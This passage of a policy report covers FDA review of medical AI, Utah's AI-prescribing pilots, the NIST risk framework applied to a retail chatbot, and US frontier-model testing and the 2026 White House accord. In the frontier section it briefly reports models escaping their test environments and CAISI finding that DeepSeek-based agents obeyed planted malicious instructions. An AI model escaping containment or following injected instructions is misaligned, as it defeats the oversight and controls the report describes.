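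The plan lists the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The cancer software's plan might allow developers to retrain the software each year on new scans and to add a second scanner brand. It could require each new version to detect at least 90% of cancers in a set of scans never used for training, with no loss of accuracy for women or for patients over 75. Developers would not release a version that failed. Extending the software from lung cancer to heart disease would fall outside the plan, because that changes what the device is for.

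These plans move some of the regulator's work to the company, which runs the later tests itself. That seems worthwhile if the plan contains firm numbers, since without a plan an old model often stays in use because replacing it is too much trouble. A plan that promised only to "maintain performance" would let the company decide almost entirely for itself which changes were acceptable.

The EU's AI Act also allows changes that the provider described in advance. But under the Medical Device Regulation, the company's notified body must still approve changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance.

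### Wellness and mental health chatbots

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded some software in 2016, including programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle and some tools that support doctors' decisions. It did not exempt software that analyses medical images, so the maker of the cancer software can't avoid review by calling it decision support.

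A chatbot often can. If its maker offers breathing exercises and encouragement to people who feel stressed, the chatbot is probably a wellness product. If the maker claims that it treats depression, it is a device, even if the underlying model and most of the conversations are identical. At a meeting of its digital health advisory committee, the FDA distinguished software that is not a device, low-risk functions for which it chooses not to enforce the rules, and mental health devices that need review before sale. General-purpose chatbots usually make no medical claim at all, and people can still talk to them about suicidal thoughts. (Companion chatbots raise further problems, especially for children.)

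Very few companies have chosen to put their products in the stricter category. When the regulatory specialist Lenz reviewed the field in *The AI Chatbot Is In*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. The boundary also matters outside mental health. In 2024, the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives personalised wellness advice, and said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

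The FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support on 6 January 2026. *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision-Making Tools*, by the lawyer Boubker, describes the update as loosening the rules. *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, finds that it mostly tightened definitions and added examples, with few real policy changes. EU device law also excludes lifestyle and well-being software, so companies in both markets have an incentive to avoid medical claims.

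Unfortunately, under this rule, a company that runs a trial and wants to tell patients the result must go through FDA review, while a competitor with no evidence can avoid review by making vaguer claims.

### The FDA's position on generative AI

A version of the cancer software that wrote a full radiology report would be harder to review. The existing software either marks a spot or doesn't, so a tester can count its mistakes. A written report can go wrong in many more ways, for instance by describing the tumour correctly but placing it in the wrong lung.

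On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI medical devices. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper would rate risk on two scales: how independently the AI acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A draft report that a radiologist checks would rank lower on the first scale than one that goes straight to the patient's doctor.

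The FDA based its idea for testing on how doctors train and qualify. The device would first go through reusable benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety, similar to an exam. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, using real patients' data or realistic encounters. For example, the company could run the software silently in a hospital and compare its reports with the radiologists' reports before anyone relied on the software. This second step matters because a model that passes the benchmark tests may still fail with blurred scans or hurried users.

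Lenz considers these methods reasonable but largely familiar, and points out that the paper discusses acceptance criteria without explaining how a company should specify what a device with variable output is supposed to do. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

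The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 submissions, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Until the FDA sets a policy, companies with generative devices have to use the existing routes.

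### What studies of reviewed devices have found

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it authorises, so researchers can check what evidence companies reported. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) covered 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that none had been done for another 218. Most of the studies with a known design used existing data, and only 12 were randomised.

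Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%), half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% (13 of 505) for devices with a reported clinical study and 7.5% (30 of 398) for the rest.

The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that testing prevented recalls. Careful companies may run more studies and also write better software, and older devices have had more time to fail. Some companies may also have run studies that they didn't report in the public summary. Still, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a cohort study, also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recall.

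*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made roughly half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also sell to more hospitals, so that someone notices faults in the devices sooner.

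A recall is an imperfect measure of harm. It often means a software update or a warning to users, and the cohort study found few devices that had formally left the market. A mediocre product that misses cancers might never be recalled. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost none of the cleared devices has a linked prospective study of whether patients do better. Radiology accounts for 78% of those devices. Regulators could reasonably require a test with radiologists and a representative set of patients before sale. Requiring a survival study for every device would be excessive, since it could take longer than the software stays current.

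### Delay and cost against harm prevented

Review also harms patients when it delays a good product. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, but the concern is legitimate.

A rough calculation with invented numbers compares the harm from delaying good software with the harm from selling bad software. Suppose hospitals would use the cancer software on 400,000 scans a year, of which 4,000 show cancer, and radiologists working alone find 80% of the cancers. If good software raises this to 85%, radiologists find 200 more cancers a year, so during a three-month review they miss 50 that they would have found with the software. Bad software lowers the rate to 75%, perhaps because radiologists stop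 looking closely where it has marked nothing. If the company recalls it after 1.2 years, the median in the study of 903 devices, radiologists will have missed 240 more cancers than they would have alone.

If *p* is the share of products that would be this bad without review, and reviewers catch all of them, review prevents more missed cancers than it causes when

240*p* > 50(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 17%. If reviewers catch only half of the bad products, the threshold rises to about 29%.

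The 5% recall rate is weak evidence that review isn't worth the wait, because it comes from devices that had already passed review. Many recalls also involve lesser faults. Nobody knows how many bad products companies would sell without review. The calculation does show that a slow review which rarely finds anything isn't worth the delay. It leaves out false alarms and the money spent on review. The 510(k) fee is small for most companies, so much of the expense is the studies and paperwork, some of which a careful company would need anyway.

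### Utah's staged release

Utah is trying to limit harm in a different way, by releasing a product to a few patients first. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients must be at least 18. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the AI chooses from preapproved treatments that go on the skin. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

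Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company says that the sample is 10% a month and that each move to a looser stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

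These criteria are clear and were set in advance. The samples are small, though probably large enough for acne creams. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of those 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the real risk could be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

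Agreement with physicians is also a weaker test than it sounds, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may accept it without much scrutiny. The reviewers are not fully independent either. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the state should want outside review. Doctronic's AI, which handles prescription renewals, recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting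 that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. Nolla, by contrast, worked with the medical board before its launch.

Staged release suits acne treatment because the harm is usually mild and shows up within weeks, when the company can still stop the release. It would work much less well for the cancer software, because a patient whose tumour the software missed may feel healthy for a year, and by then the product would have passed through every stage.

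Utah can waive only its own rules. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla remains subject to federal law, may not disclaim liability for harm its AI causes, and may not suggest that the state endorses the product. Utah's approval does not settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed and received FDA permission before the pilot began, questions the law professor Sara Gerke raised with ASCO AI in Oncology.

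## A company using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the US, an ordinary customer-service chatbot doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. A company that wants to assess one anyway can follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers any kind of AI in any industry.

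Suppose a US software company develops a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions about deliveries, returns and warranties. It builds the chatbot on another developer's general-purpose model and plans to sell it to online shops. The first customer is a furniture retailer.

### What the four functions produce

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists 72 desirable outcomes under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A company may choose the outcomes that suit it and work on them in almost any order, though NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map. A company that took the framework seriously would produce documents and tests like the following.

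Govern covers rules for the whole company. The company would write a policy that names the executive responsible for release decisions, keep an inventory of its AI systems, and plan how to switch each one off safely. It would also plan for a failure of the outside model, because the chatbot depends completely on it.

In the Map function, the company describes the chatbot and the context in which it will be used, including who will use it, what it is for, what could go wrong, and how likely and how serious each harm would be. The record might note that the retailer changes its returns policy every Christmas, that some shoppers write in Spanish, and that a parent may ask whether a cot is safe for a newborn. The company then makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. NIST wants companies to consider alternatives without AI, and a clearly written returns page might be enough.

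Under the Measure function, the company writes a test plan and a test report. For the chatbot, the tests would cover the accuracy of its answers, differences between English and Spanish, leaks of other shoppers' addresses, and attempts to trick it into granting refunds. The company also lists the risks it cannot measure. People who did not build the chatbot should help assess it, but they can be colleagues of its developers.

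In the Manage function, the company decides whether to release the product and plans what follows. For each serious risk, it chooses whether to reduce it, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. It documents the residual risk for buyers and users, and sets up monitoring, an appeals process for shoppers and a procedure for incidents. For example, staff might check 200 conversations a week and switch off refund answers if they find more than one false promise.

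### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. About half of them clearly matter for the furniture chatbot:

- confabulation, meaning false content that the system states confidently;
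- loss of privacy;
- harmful bias, including worse performance in some languages;
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as relying on it too much;
- weak information security;
- problems with components from other companies.

The other six are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; damage to the reliability of public information; intellectual property infringement; and environmental impacts. The company should still look at them briefly, because a chatbot that produces hateful text is a problem for any shop.

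The Profile also suggests more than 200 actions, by Dhiman's count, and links them to the framework's outcomes. Several suit this product well. The company could define which questions the chatbot must refuse, retest the outside model after adapting it, and write contracts that let it evaluate its supplier's processes. Many other actions are less useful to a furniture shop than to a news site. They concern content provenance, meaning where a text or image came from and who changed it, because this was one of four topics NIST's working group concentrated on.

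NIST limited the Profile to risks for which it had evidence in mid-2024. Dhiman sees a widening gap between such frameworks and AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. If the company let its chatbot pay refunds directly, a false statement could lead to a wrong payment before any employee saw it, and the company would have to work out much of how to assess that risk itself.

### From a false answer to a release decision

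Confabulation is probably the chatbot's main risk. A language model produces text that is statistically similar to its training data, and such text can be fluent but wrong. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the chatbot tells a shopper that the limit is 90 days. The shopper tries to return a $900 sofa on day 45, and the retailer refuses.

In the Map stage, the company estimates that the chatbot will answer 50,000 questions a month. A false answer about opening hours wastes a trip, while one about refunds can cost someone hundreds of dollars.

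NIST suggests measuring the risk by comparing the system's output with known correct answers, and warns against drawing conclusions from a few anecdotes. The company therefore writes 2,000 realistic questions and takes the correct answers from the retailer's policies. Staff who did not build the chatbot grade its replies. They also check every policy clause it cites, because a model can invent sources as well as facts.

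The chatbot gives 24 confident false answers, a rate of 1.2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.8%. At 1.2%, shoppers would receive about 600 false answers a month.

In the Manage stage, the company decides to display the retailer's actual policy next to each answer and to pass disputed cases to staff. Sending every refund question to a person would avoid the worst of the risk, but the company rejects this option because refunds are a main reason shoppers write. It then tests the revised chatbot on 2,000 new questions, because the developers have seen the old ones. The chatbot gives 6 false answers, or 0.3%, with a likely range of 0.1% to 0.65%. At that rate, it would still give about 150 false answers a month.

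Someone now has to decide whether 0.3% is low enough. The Profile recommends setting minimum thresholds for performance as part of the release procedure, but it does not give any. The 2023 framework likewise "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the company has to invent its own limit. If human staff give false answers 1.5% of the time, it could defend any of these rules:

| Release rule | First version (1.2%) | Revised version (0.3%) |
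|---|---|---|
| No more false answers than human staff give (1.5%) | Release | Release |
| Measured rate of at most 0.5% | Do not release | Release |
| Top of the likely range at most 0.5% | Do not release | Do not release |

Under the strictest rule, the result also depends on the size of the test. With 15 false answers in 5,000 questions, the rate would again be 0.3%, but the top of the range would fall just below 0.5%, so the revised chatbot would pass.

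All of these rules treat a wrong refund deadline the same as wrong opening hours. A careful company would set a stricter limit for answers that can cost shoppers money. It would also fix its limits before the test, as the EU's AI Act will require of the exam-marking company. No US law requires the chatbot company to do so, and an executive who has already promised the retailer a launch date may favor the first rule.

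### Should NIST set the limit?

Neither the framework nor the AI Act sets a maximum error rate. The argument for this flexibility is that a rate tolerable for questions about sofa returns would be reckless for questions about medicines. NIST adds that trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources a company needs for its most serious problems. A ten-person firm can apply part of the framework immediately and add more later. Companies have been able to use the framework since 2023, whereas detailed standards for the EU's high-risk rules are still pending.

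A company can follow the framework and still release a harmful product, because accepting a risk is one of the responses NIST lists. The company could measure the 1.2% rate correctly, accept it, have an executive sign the decision, and start giving shoppers 600 false answers a month. NIST says that development and deployment should stop when risks are unacceptable, but its examples are severe harm already happening, imminent significant harm, and catastrophic risk. Lost refunds are unlikely to qualify. NIST also acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give a company the right incentives.

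Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible. NIST is right not to set one threshold for every product, but this doesn't justify a company keeping its own threshold private. If the company gave the retailer its threshold, test questions and results, the retailer could decide whether 150 false answers a month was acceptable. The framework already recommends that companies document residual risk for buyers and users.

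### Revisions and new guidance since 2025

NIST is revising the 2023 framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, but had not released a new version by early December 2026. The blog post *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) attributes the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and predicts that the four functions will remain. In the plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes could affect the framework's outcomes on diverse teams and environmental impact, but they would hardly affect the test of refund answers, so the chatbot company has little reason to wait for the new version.

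NIST has also been working on more specific guidance. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at critical infrastructure. In July it presented a platform for grading AI models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). US agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since autumn 2026. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI, which matters most for dangerous tasks and therefore for frontier models.

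Work on what happens after release is more relevant to a shop's chatbot. The website summary *NIST AI 600-1* describes a March 2026 NIST report on gaps in monitoring, the biggest of which concerned human factors. For example, the shop can see from conversation logs that the chatbot gave a false deadline, but not whether the shopper believed it.

Responsibility for incidents is also unsettled. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026. The workshop's report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users as future work. If the developer updates the model and the chatbot starts inventing refund rules, three companies may each expect another to notice. The chatbot company should assign these responsibilities in its contracts now.

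### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

NIST does not offer a certificate, so a retailer that wants one can ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023.

According to Dhiman, the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. It requires the organisation to assess its AI risks and the impact of systems that could seriously affect people or society. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years with an annual audit.

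For the chatbot company, a certificate would mean that an outside auditor had found a working system for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. The auditor might read the chatbot's test report to see whether the company had followed its own procedure. Such an audit has some value, because a company with no procedure for retesting will sooner or later release a worse version without noticing.

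The certificate would not show the retailer how often the chatbot gives false answers or what limit the company chose. Under the standard, unacceptable risk is defined by context, contracts or the law, so two certified companies could sell chatbots with error rates of 0.3% and 5%. For a high-risk medical device, by contrast, an EU notified body also reviews the evidence for the device itself. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so the retailer should check that it includes the team that makes the chatbot.

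### How a voluntary standard gains force

A contract is the simplest way to make the framework binding. The furniture retailer could require the company to follow the framework, hand over the test report, keep false answers below 0.5% and allow an independent retest. The company would owe damages if it broke these terms. A clause that only required "alignment with the NIST framework" would achieve much less, because the company could argue that almost any documented process complied.

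Public buyers can do the same on a larger scale. Dhiman reports that the framework is increasingly an expected baseline at US agencies and in purchasing processes. A company that wanted to sell its chatbot to a city's parking department might therefore adopt the framework for all its customers, since running two procedures costs more.

If the company sold the chatbot to a bank, it would also face indirect pressure from the bank's supervisors. The OCC (2026), the federal supervisor of national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including in customer service. The framework covers testing, outside suppliers and internal audit, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. In one of its examples, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank that expects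 examiners to ask about these subjects will ask the chatbot company about them too.

Insurers can also influence the company. Before covering losses from false answers, an insurer could ask for the company's test results and incident plan, then charge more or exclude the risk if they were poor. Because the insurer would pay for those losses, it has a financial reason to care about the error rate as well as the paperwork.

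In court, the company could present its tests as evidence of reasonable care, and an injured customer could point to any steps of the framework that the company skipped. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for not taking reasonable care to ensure that its website chatbot was accurate. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The case is Canadian and the damages were only about C$650, but a US claimant could make a similar argument.

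Written records can also hurt the company, because a claimant's lawyer would want any document showing that it had accepted a 1.2% error rate. Honest companies therefore have a reason to choose a limit they could defend in public, and others to write down as little as possible.

Some states have rewarded companies for using the framework, as Colorado did in its original AI law, which it has since replaced. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or a similar recognised framework. The profile contains more than 200 optional suggestions, so it is hard to say what substantial compliance means. A legislature that wants the defence to protect customers should also require the company to show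 its thresholds and test results.

### Evidence on adoption and results

There is little evidence that the framework makes products safer. In 2023, NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to its future work and encouraged users to check whether it had improved their risk management. A company that has spent a year on the framework may be biased toward concluding that it helped.

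The evidence cited for the framework's adoption is also limited. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, calls it widely adopted in the US and points to the organisations that helped develop it and the federal agencies that refer to it in their policies. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, it had more than 240 contributors. But contributors don't necessarily use the framework, and neither their involvement nor the agency references show how many companies have changed or cancelled a release because of it.

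Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same test to chatbots from companies that use the framework and companies that do not. Careful companies may be more likely to adopt the framework, however, so the comparison would share a weakness of the recall figures for medical devices. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as using the framework, because one company may have run every test described here while another has only written a policy and named a responsible executive.

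## US federal testing of frontier models and the White House accord

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before release or to show the government the results. Since 2023 the White House has relied on promises from the largest developers, and a small federal office has tested some of their models by agreement. In June 2026 the Trump administration added a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models. In September, after models from several companies had got out of their test environments, it added a voluntary accord on controls and audits.

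### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the first seven promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out partly by independent experts.

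The companies promised to test their models by red-teaming, or adversarial testing, that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, control of autonomous systems and harm to society. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

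The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose new model only equalled GPT-4 could skip the tests without breaking the commitment. When the second group signed, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than a company's own best.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They then looked for evidence of each indicator in what the 16 companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

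The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year later than most, met four. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the commitment, and only they had agreements that let the government test their models directly.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of them got zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the lower figure fits the individual scores the paper describes. They scored best on marking AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%, but many passed only because they made no models that produce either, so the overall average somewhat overstates the companies' performance.

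These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company that red-teamed a model for months without publishing the results would get no credit, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some secrecy about how a company guards its weights is also sensible. But Wang and colleagues were lenient in places. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

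The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, and might have done the same testing without a promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them and publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months on what each company has done.

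### CAISI, the federal testing centre

The federal office that tests AI models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with the administration's new term for AI.

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to the companies' models for risk assessments. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They measured how well the models could handle biological research tasks, hack into systems and write software, and published the results once the models were out. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, it told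 the new centre to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons and to lead the government's unclassified evaluations.

CAISI can test models without anyone's permission if their weights are public. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But CAISI can test a model this way only after its release, so any warning comes too late to keep the model out of circulation.

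CAISI has no power to stop a release. If its staff found that an unreleased model gave useful help with making a nerve agent, they could tell the developer, which could then fix the problem, postpone the launch or release the model anyway. Publishing results gave the centre some influence, because a company can lose customers over a bad result.

It has now largely given up that influence. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped. It still works on guidance, such as NIST's November draft on uplift. Guidance can improve other people's tests, but a hospital or a bank can't learn from it what the government found when it tested a particular model.

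The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A new director arrived in April 2026 and left within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

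Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. If the centre still published its test results, outsiders could at least look for signs of interference.

### Thirty days of early access

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The main change was to shorten the maximum period of government access to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a consultancy's analysis.

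*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The benchmarks include a threshold above which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

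Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in the software that runs water utilities. It plans to release the model to a few trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the developer could ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer could give agencies access from 30 January. The developer and the government would then choose the partners together, possibly including utilities and security firms. The utilities could use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals had the same tool.

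This would be valuable even though no official could stop the release on 1 April. The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, so the agencies would have somewhere to send what they found.

However, the 30 days are a maximum, and a developer could offer three days or refuse to take part. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does, and the order does not specify how to count the days if a developer skips the partner stage.

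The threshold for a covered frontier model concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at planning the release of a pathogen but poor at finding software flaws would not be covered. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks, but the order does not name the centre. The order gives the head of NIST only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department. BGR notes that the May draft had left out the Commerce secretary.

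The order rules out using this scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law.

The agencies completed the framework by August, but the government has withheld it from the public. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and detailed hacking tests could help attackers. The reason for keeping the terms of participation secret is less clear, since the order classifies the benchmarking process but does not call for a classified framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a developer agrees to when it joins, or what happens if the tests go badly.

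### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord is two pages long, including the signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

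- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems found;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

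The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways, and that they would meet regularly to develop standards. The accord acknowledges that it may one day make sense to turn these measures into law.

Under the third layer, the auditor examines the company's controls but does not decide whether a model is safe to release. For example, if a company records every internet connection a model makes during testing, an auditor could confirm that the records were complete without asking whether a model with strong hacking abilities should have had internet access.

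The accord is weaker than the promises of 2023 in one respect. Those promises called for testing before release, whereas the accord's controls apply during training and deployment, and none of its four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. The accord is stronger in that it includes a board committee and an outside check of a company's whole system of controls, neither of which the companies promised in 2023. Its signatories are also fewer and more alike, which meets one of the recommendations from Wang and colleagues.

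Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies' survival was at stake if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but Google can't see inside OpenAI's test environment, so it would usually learn of a failure there only when everyone else did.

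### Deadlines for the auditors and the boards

The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments. (The list of companies now has SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk heads both.)

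| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and its power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the last controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict they must be |
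| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

These deadlines are in an awkward order because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check them against. A company could sensibly use that month to get the auditor's comments on a draft, but it could also use it to write standards that it already meets. The board committee might meet on the day the standards are due, when it could confirm that they exist but could hardly tell whether they work.

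Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release new models in February and May, and receive the first report in the autumn while still meeting every commitment that has a date.

The announced commitments do not require the companies to publish the auditors' reports. The reports go to the board committee, whose members have a duty to the company and its shareholders. A customer who wanted to know whether the auditor had found a serious weakness would have to ask the company and rely on its answer.

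There is also no penalty for missing a deadline. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no means of enforcement and had not explained by early November how it would monitor the companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise about safety could count as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

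The accord also doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the point is easy to verify from the commitments. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, ask it to examine only one of them, and announce that it had an external auditor.

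### An obligation without a penalty

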